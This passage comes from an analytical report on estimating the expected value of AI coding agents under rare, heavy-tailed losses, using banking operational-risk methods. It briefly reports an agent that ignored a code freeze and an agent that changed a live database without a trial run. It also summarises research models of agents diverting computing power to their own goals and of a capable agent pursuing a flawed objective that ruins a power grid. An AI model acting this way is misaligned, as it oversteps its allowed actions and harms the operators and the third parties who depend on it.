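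Researchers can also miss disasters by removing unusual cases, as Faros may have done when it excluded outliers. The closest equivalent in METR's trial was leaving unfinished tasks out of the analysis. Developers deliberately dropped 24 tasks, including 11 that proved too hard, and failed to finish another 13. The researchers reviewed the 24 and found no sign that developers had dropped them because of their AI access. But a study that counts only completed tasks will omit any task where an agent makes such a mess that the developer gives up.

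Finally, METR counted only the time of the developer doing the task. If an agent's mistake had taken up a reviewer's day or broken the software for thousands of users, the result would not have included those people's losses.

### When the model changes

A study long enough to measure a rare risk will probably still be running when newer models replace the one being studied. Three major Anthropic models came out during He and colleagues' study, in September 2025, November 2025 and February 2026, and the company's logs don't record which model a developer was using. The study's 196,212 pull requests therefore include work done with several models, as well as work done without AI.

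The company averaged about 7,000 pull requests a month over the whole period, or 21,000 in three months at that rate. Even if none of those 21,000 led to an incident, we could conclude only that the incident rate was below 1 in 7,000. Collecting three million pull requests would take about 36 years.

Pooling the records of several versions gives a larger sample, but it assumes that the new version is no more dangerous than the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini warn that even a bug fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it could make the software. They also consider a development process that has succeeded n times in a row. For someone who starts with no opinion about the process, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so after four safe models, the fifth would have a five in six chance of being safe.

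That is probably too pessimistic for a minor update, since most of the system stays the same. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) covers the case where the new system is thought to be better than the old one, and proposes a deliberately cautious way to use the old system's failure history.

Suppose an old model has completed three million independent tasks without a disaster, so its disaster rate is probably below one in a million. Its successor is better in most respects, but there is a 10% chance that it has a new flaw that causes a disaster on 1 in 10,000 tasks. The successor's expected disaster rate is then at least 1 in 100,000, ten times the old model's upper bound. Running more tasks on the old model without a disaster would not lower the successor's expected rate.

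If the new model completed 30,000 independent tasks without a disaster, the probability that it had the flaw would fall from 10% to less than 1%. At the average rate at He and colleagues' company, that many pull requests would take about four months, which is longer than the gap between any two of the three releases.

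## How do operational-risk methods put a figure on rare losses?

Banks have long faced the same shortage of data. A bank would need centuries of records to learn how often a rogue trader or a failed computer system will cost it a billion dollars, yet regulators require it to hold enough capital to survive such a loss. Operational risk is the banking term for the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events. *Implementing Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk* (Shevchenko, 2009) includes legal costs in this definition but excludes damage to reputation, and gives Société Générale's €4.9 billion loss in 2008 as an example. If a coding agent deleted a bank's database, the resulting loss would also count as operational.

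Many banks adopted the loss distribution approach, which models the frequency and severity of losses separately and combines them into a distribution of total yearly loss. An analyst can use it to extrapolate from observed, moderately large losses to losses larger than any on record, but the accuracy of the result depends on the extrapolation.

### The loss distribution approach

The analyst starts by defining types of event, to avoid averaging different kinds of loss together. Basel II, the international banking rules of 2004, used eight business lines and seven event types, for 56 combinations. Few banks had enough losses to fill them all. *On the Selection of Loss Severity Distributions to Model Operational Risk* (2021) notes that an analyst may combine business lines when estimating severity. An organisation with coding agents might separate deletions, outages, leaks and runaway bills,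 and separate agents that can reach live systems from those that can't.

For each type, the analyst then fits a frequency distribution, usually the Poisson:

```
P(N = k) = λ^k × e^(−λ) / k!
```

N is the number of events in a year and λ is its average, which the analyst estimates by dividing the number of past events by the number of years. The Poisson distribution assumes that events occur independently. If one faulty model update could cause many incidents at once, yearly counts will vary more than the Poisson distribution allows. The negative binomial distribution allows for this extra variation, and *Robust Estimation of Operational Risk* (2010) lists it as the other usual choice.

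Severity needs more care. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve, often fits ordinary losses reasonably well. For losses above some high threshold u, analysts often switch to a generalised Pareto distribution:

```
P(X − u > y, given X > u) = (1 + ξ × y / β)^(−1/ξ)
```

Here β sets the scale and ξ sets how heavy the tail is. The justification for this formula comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of very large observations. For a wide range of distributions, the amount by which losses exceed a threshold follows the formula more closely as the threshold rises. Shevchenko calls the choice of threshold critical. A low threshold includes ordinary losses to which the theory doesn't apply, and a high one leaves few losses to fit.

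Finally, the analyst combines the two distributions. The total loss for a year is the sum of a random number of random losses:

```
S = X1 + X2 + ... + XN
E[S] = E[N] × E[X]
```

The second line gives the expected yearly loss if frequency and severity are independent. The full distribution of S rarely has a simple formula, so the analyst simulates it. For each simulated year, a computer draws a number of events, draws a severity for each and adds up the severities. It repeats this for at least 100,000 years. The 99.9% value at risk is the yearly total that only one year in 1,000 exceeds. The conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the mean total in those worst years.

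### A worked example

Suppose an organisation expects 0.2 severe incidents a year, or one every five years. Each costs at least $100,000, and the chance that a loss exceeds x dollars is

```
P(X > x) = (100,000 / x)^1.2
```

This is a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 1.2. The tail index, α, equals 1/ξ in the generalised Pareto formula, and a lower index means a heavier tail. The example needs no separate distribution for ordinary losses because it leaves out everything below $100,000. The main results are:

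```
median loss          = 100,000 × 2^(1/1.2)         ≈ $178,000
mean loss            = 100,000 × 1.2 / (1.2 − 1)   = $600,000
expected yearly loss = 0.2 × 600,000               = $120,000
```

In 82% of years, the organisation has no severe incident at all. To find the loss in a very bad year, we can use what Böcker and Klüppelberg call the single-loss approximation. When severities have a heavy tail, an enormous yearly total almost always comes from one enormous loss, not from several moderate ones. The chance that the year's total exceeds s is therefore about the expected number of losses times the chance that any one of them exceeds s. Setting this to 0.1% gives

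```
0.2 × (100,000 / s)^1.2 = 0.001
s = 100,000 × 200^(1/1.2) ≈ $8.3 million
```

Adjusting the estimate for the year's other losses adds only about $120,000. The CVaR is much larger, at about $50 million, because with a Pareto tail it is about α/(α − 1) times the value at risk, here six times $8.3 million.

Simulation would give a similar answer, with some error. In 100,000 simulated years, the 99.9% value at risk is roughly the 100th largest annual loss. Shevchenko's formula for the sampling error gives a 95% interval from about the 120th largest to the 80th largest, which here is $7.1 million to $10 million. Simulating more years would narrow the interval but add no information about real incidents.

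### Capital for a bad year and expected loss

The net productivity calculation uses the expected loss of $120,000 a year. The $8.3 million is the amount the organisation would need to cover its losses in all but the worst year in 1,000. Subtracting it from the yearly gain would treat that loss as if it happened every year. If agents bring in $500,000 a year after other costs, and the whole $120,000 is in addition to the losses human developers would cause, the organisation is $380,000 a year better off in expectation.

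The bad-year figures still matter for survival. If the organisation would fail after losing $5 million, its chance of failing in any one year is about 0.18%. Holding a reserve also costs money. If keeping $8.3 million available costs 5% a year, the organisation pays about $415,000 annually, more than three times its expected loss. The net-productivity calculation should include this annual cost but not the reserve itself.

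Value at risk does not measure how large losses become beyond the chosen level, so many risk analysts prefer CVaR, also called expected shortfall. The Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026) would replace value at risk with expected shortfall for banks' trading losses, on the grounds that it accounts better for tail risk.

### Sensitivity to the tail index

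The next table keeps the frequency at 0.2 a year and the minimum loss at $100,000, and varies only the tail index:

| Tail index | Median loss | Mean loss | Expected yearly loss | 99.9% yearly loss (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | $141,000 | $200,000 | $40,000 | $1.4 million |
| 1.5 | $159,000 | $300,000 | $60,000 | $3.4 million |
| 1.2 | $178,000 | $600,000 | $120,000 | $8.3 million |
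| 1.1 | $188,000 | $1.1 million | $220,000 | $12.4 million |
| 1.0 | $200,000 | Infinite | Infinite | $20 million |
| 0.7 | $269,000 | Infinite | Infinite | $194 million |

When the tail index falls from 1.5 to 1.1, the median loss rises by less than a fifth, but the expected yearly loss almost quadruples. Someone who had seen only a few typical incidents could not tell the two cases apart.

A standard way to estimate the index is the Hill estimator, which Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, describe. It uses only the k largest losses on record:

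```
1 / α ≈ average of ln(loss / threshold) over the k largest losses
```

The threshold is the smallest of those k losses. The standard error is about α/√k, so with 50 large losses and a true index of 1.2, the estimate would usually fall between 0.87 and 1.53. At 1.53, the mean loss in the example is about $290,000, and at 0.87 it is infinite. Chen and Wang suggest using roughly the top 1% to 5% of losses, so an analyst would need a record of 1,000 to 5,000 losses to have 50 in that range.

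The estimate also depends on the choice of distribution. Suppose an analyst models the amount above $100,000 with a lognormal distribution that matches the Pareto example at the median and the 90th percentile. Under both distributions, half of losses exceed $178,000 and a tenth exceed $681,000. But the lognormal has a mean of $366,000 instead of $600,000, and its 99.9% yearly loss is about $4.5 million instead of $8.3 million. A record of ten losses would give little basis for choosing between them.

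### Why short records usually understate the mean

With a heavy tail, much of the mean comes from losses that a short record probably doesn't contain. In the example, only one loss in 100 exceeds $4.6 million, but these losses contribute 46% of the mean. Ten losses would take 50 years to accumulate, and there is a 90% chance that none of them would exceed $4.6 million. In that case, their expected average would be about $325,000, little more than half the true mean.

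The remaining 10% of records include at least one loss above $4.6 million, and many of them overstate the mean, some enormously. The overestimates and underestimates cancel when averaged over all possible records, but an organisation has only one record, and it probably understates the mean.

Fitted models can err in the other direction. If an analyst is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate ξ by 0.2, the values at risk in the example are about $24 million and $2.9 million. Their average is about $13 million, well above the true $8.3 million. *Estimating Operational Risk Capital with Greater Accuracy, Precision, and Robustness* (2014) connects the problem to Jensen's inequality, a result about averages of curved functions. It adds that the error can be so large because the capital figure is essentially one very high percentile of the severity distribution, where there are hardly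 any data.

The frequency is also uncertain. One event in five years gives an estimate of 0.2 a year, but the 95% interval runs from about one event in 200 years to slightly more than one a year. Even if the organisation knew the mean loss was exactly $600,000, its expected yearly loss could be anywhere from $3,000 to $670,000. *Calculation of aggregate loss distributions* (2010) warns that such uncertainty can have a significant effect when losses are rare and severe.

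### When the mean is infinite

A tail index of 1 or below gives an infinite mean because each tenfold band of losses ($100,000 to $1 million, $1 million to $10 million, and so on without limit) adds at least as much to the mean as the band below it. With an index of 1, every band adds the same $230,000. With an index of 0.7, each band adds about twice as much as the one below it. With an index of 1.2, each band adds only about 63% as much as the one below it, so the total is finite.

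The average of past losses therefore never settles. It tends to rise as losses accumulate, because each new largest loss is big enough to raise it.

No real loss is infinite, since there is only so much money in the world. Chen and Wang accept this but defend infinite-mean models because they sometimes fit the data better. An analyst can put a cap on losses, but they warn that such corrections can give varying or misleading results. In the example, the mean loss would depend on the cap as follows:

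| Tail index | Cap of $10 million | Cap of $1 billion | No cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | $401,000 | $521,000 | $600,000 |
| 1.0 | $561,000 | $1.02 million | Infinite |
| 0.7 | $1.09 million | $5.05 million | Infinite |

With an index of 0.7, raising the cap from $10 million to $1 billion makes the mean almost five times as large. Past incidents may provide little evidence of where the cap should be, so the analyst has to justify it some other way. A company can't lose more than it is worth, so its worth is a natural cap when only its own losses count. Its customers and other third parties can lose more than that, so a calculation for society needs a higher cap.

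If losses have infinite means both with agents and in the human baseline, the difference between the two means is undefined, and so is net productivity. Applying the same cap to losses in both cases makes the difference finite, but its size then depends on the cap.

### How heavy are the tails of software losses?

The closest field with published estimates is cyber risk, where the evidence suggests very heavy tails. Chen and Wang report that earlier studies put the tail index for cyber losses between 0.6 and 0.7. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) examined losses from 2008 to 2020 and found indices mostly below 1 across business sectors and risk types. Software projects may have similarly heavy tails even without an attacker, since Chen and Wang also cite a study in which the largest cost overruns on IT projects can have an index of 1 or less.

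These results don't carry over directly to coding agents. Attackers choose valuable targets and try to do harm, whereas an agent's mistake may hit something worthless. Data from many companies may also have a heavier tail than any one company's losses. Chen and Wang note that company sizes follow a power law with an index of about 1, so if a deletion cost every company the same share of its value, the pooled losses would have an index of about 1 too. This variation in size adds no uncertainty for a company deciding whether to use an agent, because it already knows its own size.

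However, the published record of agent failures does not rule out an infinite mean loss. The tail may also differ by type of incident. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) fits Poisson and generalised Pareto distributions to cyber damages and compares types of attack by their tail index. Losses from runaway cloud bills probably have a lighter tail than losses from leaks of customer records, because someone will eventually notice the bill.

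#### Knight Capital

In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost about $460 million after a faulty software deployment caused erroneous automated trades. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) includes this figure in a list of public losses. The incident predates coding agents, but it shows how much a deployment error can cost when software can commit a company's money without human approval.

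In the Pareto example, about one loss in 25,000 would reach $460 million, the size of Knight's loss. At 0.2 losses a year, that would happen about once in 124,000 years. Losses at least that large still contribute 18.5% of the $600,000 mean. An organisation that couldn't lose that much should therefore use a lower mean, while a trading firm might need a much higher one.

Knight's loss can't show how often such losses occur. Xu and colleagues chose cases for their size and use them only to check that the severities they assume are plausible. Adding such a case to an ordinary record would distort the average. For example, if ten incidents cost $300,000 each, including Knight as an eleventh would raise the average to about $42 million.

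The same list includes the $500 million that Delta Air Lines said it lost in 2024 after a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike. That amount is disputed, but if it is roughly right, a company can lose more from a software supplier's mistake than Knight lost from its own.

### The four inputs

No bank had enough data on large losses of its own, so Basel II required banks that used their own models to combine four kinds of evidence. Each kind has a possible counterpart for coding agents.

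Internal losses came from the bank's own records, which had to cover at least five years, or three when the bank first adopted the method. Banks typically recorded losses above about €10,000. Shevchenko notes that for many types of event, these records contained few or no very large losses. An organisation using agents would need to log each incident's cost and whether an agent was involved, and count the tasks in which an incident could have occurred. The data in He et al. don't include the cost of failures, and few organisations can have five years of relevant history because agents are too new.

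External losses came from other banks, through a consortium that pools its members' losses above €20,000 and a commercial database of publicly reported losses above $1 million. These data omit many companies that collapsed, and a loss at a large bank may not be a good guide for a small one. For AI agents, collections of public failure reports are the nearest equivalent, but they seldom give a cost and never give the number of tasks. Xu and colleagues say that systematic insurance claim histories for AI agents do not yet exist.

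Anyone who uses external losses has to apply the same minimum loss size to frequency and severity. In the Pareto example, losses above $1 million average $6 million. An organisation that took this average from press reports and multiplied it by its own rate of 0.2 incidents a year would get an expected annual loss of $1.2 million. This is ten times the correct figure, because the rate of 0.2 covers every loss above $100,000 and only about 6% of those exceed $1 million.

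In scenario analysis, experienced managers estimate what could go wrong, how often and at what cost. Of the inputs to operational-risk methods, this is the most developed for agents. In one of Xu and colleagues' cases, an agent must fix date-handling code and update a live database. It reads files, edits the code and runs the tests, then changes the database without a trial run. Their formula scores each action by how hard it is to reverse and how much it could affect, then converts the scores into a 22.1% chance of failure. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453.

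The 22.1% depends on default constants in the formula rather than a count of how often such updates failed. If the true chance were 1%, the expected loss would be $292. An expert review of 300 of the study's risk labels left 295 unchanged, but Xu and colleagues say this does not validate the dollar amounts. They present their results as a way to compare policies, not as final rates. Scenario analysis in banks, which Shevchenko calls very subjective, has the same weakness.

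Indicators of the business environment and internal controls are meant to make the estimate reflect current conditions as well as past ones. For agents, they would include whether an agent holds credentials for live systems, whether backups are stored separately and whether a person approves destructive commands. An organisation can record all of these today, but it would still have to guess how much each one changes the frequency or severity of losses.

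#### Combining the inputs

Banks often combined the inputs with improvised rules, such as a weighted average of internal and external frequencies. In an interview that Shevchenko quotes, a risk executive said of the problem, "I don't think anybody has a solution for that at the moment". Shevchenko favours Bayesian inference, in which the analyst starts with an estimate from outside evidence and updates it as internal data arrive. For a Poisson frequency, a common version is

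```
updated yearly rate = (a + events observed) / (b + years observed)
```

The starting estimate of the incident rate is a/b, where b is the number of years of data the estimate counts as. Suppose experts estimate 0.2 incidents a year and the organisation treats this as equal to ten years of data, so a is 2 and b is 10. After three more years, the estimate falls to 2/13, or 0.15, if there were no incidents, and rises to 3/13, or 0.23, if there was one.

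The method keeps the estimate above zero even after a few years without a loss. But the organisation had to decide how many years of data the experts' opinion was worth, and it chose ten. If it had chosen one, three years without a loss would have cut the estimate to 0.05.

### What happened to the method in banking

Basel II let banks calculate their operational-risk capital in three ways. The simplest set it at 15% of average yearly gross income, and the second used a different percentage for each business line. Under the third, the advanced measurement approach, a bank could use its own model if its regulator approved. The model had to estimate the 99.9th percentile of yearly losses, a level that losses should exceed once in 1,000 years, from as little as five years of internal data.

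Early evidence suggested that some of these estimates would be very unstable. In 2004, Moscadelli analysed losses that the Basel Committee, which writes the international rules, had collected from many banks. Chen and Wang report that the tail indices for the eight business lines ranged from 0.7 to 1.2. Six were below 1, which implies an infinite mean, but only two were significantly so. For the other four, the data were insufficient to tell whether the mean was finite.

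Neslehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin (2006), in *Infinite Mean Models and the LDA for Operational Risk*, examined what such heavy tails would do to the loss distribution approach. If losses in one business line have an infinite mean, so do the bank's total losses. They also questioned the usual assumptions about diversification. Basel II allowed a bank to hold less capital if, under its model, separate risks were unlikely to strike in the same year. For two identical, independent risks with a tail index of 1.2, the combined 99.9th-percentile yearly loss is about 1.8 times that of one risk alone, so the bank benefits from diversification. With an index of 0.7, it is about 2.7 times that of one risk, which is more than the two separate figures added together.

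Bank losses may have finite means despite the critique. Shevchenko notes that controls might limit the largest losses, and that other distributions are available. Dutta and Perry used one of these, a four-parameter distribution called g-and-h, to analyse bank losses collected in 2004. If losses follow g-and-h, the generalised Pareto formula becomes accurate only at extremely high thresholds, so estimates based on the formula may be wrong. Two careful analysts could therefore defend very different capital figures for the same bank.

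Regulators cited a similar problem when they abandoned internal models for operational risk. The Basel Committee's *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016) proposed removing the advanced measurement approach because it was complex and banks' modelling practices varied so widely that their results were hard to compare. The Committee said that this had eroded confidence in banks' capital ratios. The final reforms, which the BIS (Bank for International Settlements) summarised in 2017, limited internal models more generally to reduce unwarranted variation between banks. Clifford Chance's *What are the Basel 3.1 reforms?* explains that the reforms ended the use of internal models for operational risk.

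The 2016 version of the replacement combined figures from a bank's financial statements with its past losses. Countries have adopted it at different times and in different forms. ORX, the consortium that pools data on bank losses, lists Australia as adopting it in January 2023 without counting past losses, and Canada as adopting it a month later with past losses included.

The United States has not yet finished the change. The OCC's *Regulatory Capital* (2026) describes a March 2026 proposal to drop the advanced approaches for the largest banks and base operational-risk capital on business volume. Schroeder's *Bowman* (2026) reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December 2026 that she expected a final vote by the end of the year.

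Mignola, Ugoccioni and Cope (2016) tested the proposed version of the standardised approach on hypothetical and realistic cases. They found that it responded poorly to changes in a bank's risk, and that its results generally varied more between banks than those of models fitted to loss data. If they are right, the reform did not achieve its main purpose, which was comparability between banks.

For coding agents, a formula based on business volume would be of little use, because a bank's required capital would stay the same whether or not it gave an agent full access to its live databases. The loss distribution approach can at least represent a change in access, as a higher or lower frequency or severity of losses. An organisation using it for an internal decision doesn't need its figure to match a competitor's, so it can report a range instead of picking one tail index. In the Pareto example,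 indices from 1.5 to 1.1 give an expected loss of between $60,000 and $220,000 a year, so an agent that gains $500,000 a year is worth using anywhere in that range. If the index could be 1 or below, the decision depends on the cap.

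## Can average time saved hide a negative expected value?

An agent can save time on almost every task and still lose money in expectation, through losses so rare that most records don't contain one. The possibility of a hidden loss doesn't show that one exists, and for an ordinary software company it would have to be very large to cancel the gains.

### The break-even incident rate

An agent is worth using on average if the ordinary gain per task exceeds the added chance of an incident times its mean cost. The break-even incident rate is the added chance at which the two are equal:

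```
break-even rate = ordinary gain per task / mean severity
                = $40 / $10,000,000
                = 1 in 250,000
```

The $40 per task is net of the costs of tools, review and routine repairs. A team that completes 10,000 tasks a year therefore gains $400,000 annually. At the break-even rate, it also has a $10 million incident about once every 25 years, which cancels the gain. By the rule of three, the team would need about 750,000 tasks without an incident, or 75 years of work, to be 95% confident that its incident rate is no higher than the break-even rate.

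Any uncertainty about the mean loss carries over to the break-even rate. If the mean loss could be anywhere from $3 million to $30 million, the break-even rate could be anywhere from 1 in 75,000 to 1 in 750,000.

*Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (2025) derives a similar rule for choosing between an agent and a chat assistant. An agent that saves time is worth using if its failure rate exceeds the assistant's by less than the saving per task divided by the mean cost of a failure. The rule also applies to individual tasks. If an agent saves $40 per task and fails on one more task in 10,000 than the assistant, it is worth using on any task where a failure would cost less than $400,000.

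The paper concludes that a heavy tail of failure costs favours adopting agents earlier, but that is true only if the agent is the more reliable option. If the agent is faster but less reliable, a heavy tail weakens the case for adopting it.

### A survey of 100 firms

Suppose that every firm in an industry gains $1 million a year from agents, and that agents also give each firm a 0.5% chance of losing $300 million that year. The expected loss is $1.5 million, so the average firm is $0.5 million a year worse off. Researchers survey 100 of these firms after one year. If the losses are independent, the possible results are:

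| Firms in the survey with a loss | Chance | Average result per firm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | +$1 million |
| One | 30% | −$2 million |
| Two or more | 9% | −$5 million or worse |

The survey will most likely find that every firm gained. If it includes one loss, it will overstate the average harm fourfold. No survey of this size can produce the true figure of −$0.5 million, although the average over many surveys would be right.

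Some common research practices would hide the loss even when it occurred. A survey that reports the median will show a gain of $1 million unless half the firms have had a disaster. If a $300 million loss puts a firm out of business and researchers contact only surviving firms, they will always find a gain.

A longer or larger study would help if the losses are independent. The break-even chance of a loss is 1 in 300 a year, so 900 firm-years without a loss would be reasonably good evidence that agents are worth using. At the true rate of 0.5%, the chance of at least one loss in 900 firm-years is 99%.

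But if all the firms use the same model, and a flaw in it would cause losses at all of them in the same year, a survey of 100 firms has a 99.5% chance of recording no loss. Xu and colleagues show that with a common shock of this kind, the average loss stays unpredictable no matter how many customers it covers. In the example, the standard deviation of the survey average is $2.1 million with 100 firms and $0.2 million with 10,000 if losses are independent, but $21 million for any number of firms if the flaw is fully shared.

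A conspicuous failure can also hide a positive expected value. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) observes that the benefits of automation build up gradually while its failures are abrupt, and that one conspicuous failure can discourage adoption more than its likelihood justifies. If the chance of a $300 million loss were only 0.1% a year, each firm would be $0.7 million better off on average. About one survey in ten would still include such a loss and show a negative average.

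### The peso problem

Economists use the term "peso problem" for the effect of a rare event that is missing from the data. In the 1970s, Mexico had pegged the peso to the dollar for more than 20 years, yet Mexican bank deposits paid more interest than American ones. Moving money to Mexico looked like a risk-free profit. Milton Friedman reasoned that the extra interest reflected fear of a devaluation, and in 1976 the peso fell by 46%.

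For example, an extra 3 percentage points of interest a year would roughly compensate a saver for a 6.5% annual chance of such a fall. The saver would still have about an even chance of going ten years without a devaluation, and during that time would seem to be earning extra money at no risk.

*Do Peso Problems Explain the Returns to the Carry Trade?* (Burnside, Eichenbaum and colleagues, 2008) looks for a hidden loss of this kind in the carry trade, in which investors borrow a currency with low interest rates and lend one with high rates. The trade was profitable on average, and its payoffs did not move with the stock market or other usual measures of risk. The researchers compared it with a hedged version that adds currency options to limit the loss from a large exchange-rate movement. After adjusting for risk, they found that the hedged trade's average payoff was statistically indistinguishable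 from zero. They concluded that the unhedged trade's profits compensate investors for the risk of an event that did not happen during the period they studied.

The argument is hard to test. An earlier version of *Do Peso Problems Explain the Returns to the Carry Trade?* argued against a peso problem because the hedged and unhedged trades had similar average payoffs. The later version concluded from that similarity that the missing event would cause only moderate losses, but at a time when investors especially needed the money. Burnside and his colleagues acknowledge that their method can always find some hidden event that would explain the profits, so they checked their estimate against stock-market data, which gave a consistent answer.

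The same caution applies to coding agents. A disaster that hasn't yet been observed could cancel any measured gain, so a claim that one does needs separate evidence, such as how much damage an agent's permissions would let it do. Investors can also get some evidence about rare losses from option prices, but no such prices exist for coding agent failures.

An event that hasn't happened yet can also make a poor decision-maker look skilled. In *The Hedge Fund Game*, Foster and Young (2007) imagine a fund manager who starts with $100 million and sells options on an event with a 10% chance of occurring each year. He puts the fund's money, including $11 million from selling the options, into Treasury bills paying 4%. In nine years out of ten, the options expire worthless and the fund earns 15.5%. In the tenth, it pays out $111 million, leaving investors with about $4.5 million.

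The expected return before fees is only about 4.4%, but Oz has a 59% chance of completing five years without a crash. Over those five years, he can expect more than $19 million in fees. Foster and Young prove that any pay scheme without penalties for poor performance has this weakness, and that investors can't reliably detect it from a fund's record. An honest manager who believed in the strategy would produce the same results.

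A manager who gives agents broad access to live systems is in a similar position, because the gains come every quarter and the loss may not come before the manager's next promotion. The comparison is limited because, unlike Oz, agents produce useful work.

Pre-release tests of AI systems can also miss rare failures. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) notes that developers may test a system on thousands or millions of inputs, while users may later give it billions. If a system's behaviour on common inputs reveals little about its behaviour on rare ones, no forecast based only on common inputs can predict the rare failures.

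### Adding a rare loss to Google's example

Google's sample firm, with $100 million in revenue, shows how large a hidden loss would have to be. The time its staff save, less the cost of extra downtime, is worth about $10.7 million a year. If agents also add a small yearly chance of a disaster, the loss that would cancel this gain is $10.7 million divided by that chance. The table repeats the calculation for Google's full first-year benefit, which deducts tools, training and the learning period, and for a later year without the learning period:

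| Yearly benefit that the loss must cancel | Mean loss needed at 1% a year | Mean loss needed at 5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| $10.7 million (time saved less downtime) | $1.07 billion | $213 million |
| $6.6 million (later year, after tools and training) | $658 million | $132 million |
| $3.3 million (first year, after all costs) | $328 million | $66 million |

A company with $100 million in revenue usually doesn't have $1 billion of its own money to lose. If the whole firm is worth $500 million, a 1% yearly chance of losing everything has an expected cost of $5 million a year. That is less than half of the $10.7 million gain but more than the first-year benefit.

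These figures support the view in The Agile Admin's *DORA AI Coding Report Breakdown*, a software practitioner's review, that accepting some failures to ship more software is a net financial win. The review compares this trade-off to accepting an occasional cloud outage because running everything in several regions would cost more. The argument is convincing for outages, whose cost a firm can roughly estimate, but it doesn't cover losses the firm has never seen.

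#### Which firms could lose that much?

Most outages cost far less than the amounts in the table. In a survey by Uptime Institute (2026), which studies data-centre reliability, 57% of respondents said their most recent major outage cost more than $100,000, and one in five said their most recent impactful outage cost more than $1 million.

Splunk's *Beyond the $600 Billion Cost of Downtime* (2026), based on a survey of executives, puts the average annual cost of downtime at $300 million for each of the very large companies in the Global 2000. Splunk sells monitoring software, so it benefits from a high figure. But large companies also gain more from agents. A company with 100 times the sample firm's staff and the same gain per person would gain about $1.07 billion a year. A failure with a 1% chance of happening each year would have to cost $107 billion to cancel that gain.

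The potential loss per developer therefore matters more than the size of the company. The sample firm gains about $21,300 a year per technical employee. At the same rate, a team of 20 maintaining a payment system would gain $426,000 a year. A 1% chance each year of a $43 million loss would cancel that gain, and a payment system could plausibly lose that much.

Exposure also depends on how quickly a mistake takes effect. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) separates the chance that a system fails from the chance that the failure causes harm, which depends on the level of automation. Its example is Knight Capital. A faulty trading program can lose money within minutes, while a faulty pull request loses nothing until somebody merges it. Trading firms, payment processors and companies whose updates reach many customers at once are therefore more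 likely to get a negative expected value from coding agents than a firm building internal reports.

#### Counting harm to third parties

Suppose the disaster that destroys the $500 million firm also costs its customers $1 billion. If the chance of disaster is 1% a year, the total expected loss is $15 million, which exceeds the $10.7 million gain. The firm bears only $5 million of that loss. According to Uptime Institute, outside providers of computing and data-centre services accounted for about two-thirds of publicly reported outages over nine years, so a failure at one company often affects many others.

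Third parties also benefit from faster software development, so counting only the harm to them would be unfair. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that productivity gains from AI could add up to 5.4% to US GDP over ten years. Customers and workers would receive some of that gain.

When many firms contribute to the same risk, each can correctly calculate that agents are worthwhile even though all end up worse off. Suppose 1,000 firms each gain $10 million a year from agents, and each firm's agents add 1 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of an event that costs every firm $2 billion. Adopting agents raises a firm's own expected loss by $20,000 a year. But the total chance of the event is 1% a year, so each firm's expected loss is $20 million, twice its gain.

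*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models an economy with this kind of shared risk. AI agents divert some computing power from their owners' work to a task of their own, such as scoring well on a test, and the more they divert in total, the higher the chance of a shared loss. Firms treat that chance as beyond their control, so they can invest too much in AI.

In a version with two industries, however, firms can invest too little. Expanding AI in one industry can make the other's product scarce and more valuable, which gives agents in that second industry more reason to do useful work. When Pinter asked leading language models for plausible values for the one-industry version, their central answers implied little diversion for now. The values are guesses, and the economic model covers agents that pursue the wrong goal, not accidents like a deleted database.

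Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, discuss a more extreme case, a superintelligent coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid and pursues a goal based on the number of outages and the results of periodic tests. They argue that an incompetent agent would do little damage because it could hardly get a pull request accepted, but that a sufficiently capable one could pursue its imperfect goal in ways that the utility never intended and that ruin the grid's value to people. Their theorem covers agents with fixed goals under particular conditions, so it gives no failure rate for present agents. If it applies to real systems, a good record with weaker agents would not be reassuring about stronger ones.

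### Human error, prevention and windfalls

People cause disasters too, so only the difference between the harm agents cause and the harm people would cause matters. BRG's *When Cyber Meets Concrete* cites a 2025 report that found nearly 40% of organisations had suffered a major outage from human error in three years, or about 16% a year if the years are independent. In Uptime's 2026 findings, the leading cause of such outages was failure to follow procedures. An agent might follow procedures more consistently than a tired engineer, although Replit's agent ignored a code freeze.

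If agents lowered the yearly chance of a $213 million loss from 2% to 1%, they would be worth an extra $2.1 million a year to the sample firm, and if they raised it to 3%, they would cost the firm the same amount. The surveys of human error can't show which is more likely, because they cover mostly ordinary outages and don't compare people with agents doing the same work.

Agents could also prevent disasters, for example by noticing a faulty backup, or shorten them by helping engineers find the cause. Uptime reports that outages per site have declined for five years in a row, but the decline began before coding agents were widely used. Faros found that incidents took longer to resolve as AI use rose, but it had no control group. Comparing recovery times for similar incidents with and without agents would provide better evidence. Prevention is harder to measure because prevented disasters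 usually go unrecorded.

Most damage is also recoverable, which can greatly raise the break-even rate. In the sessions that Tang and colleagues examined, easily reversed damage was more than 100 times as common as damage that was hard to reverse. Suppose a deletion costs $20 million if the data are permanently lost, but 99% of the time engineers can restore them for $20,000. The mean cost is then about $220,000, and an agent that gains $40 per task breaks even at about 1 deletion in 5,500 tasks. If no deletion were recoverable, the break-even rate would be 1 in 500,000.

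The one deletion in 100 that engineers can't reverse accounts for 91% of the mean cost. A firm that regularly tests its backups has direct evidence about how many deletions it can't reverse. Backups don't help with leaked records, because restoring the originals doesn't retrieve the copies.

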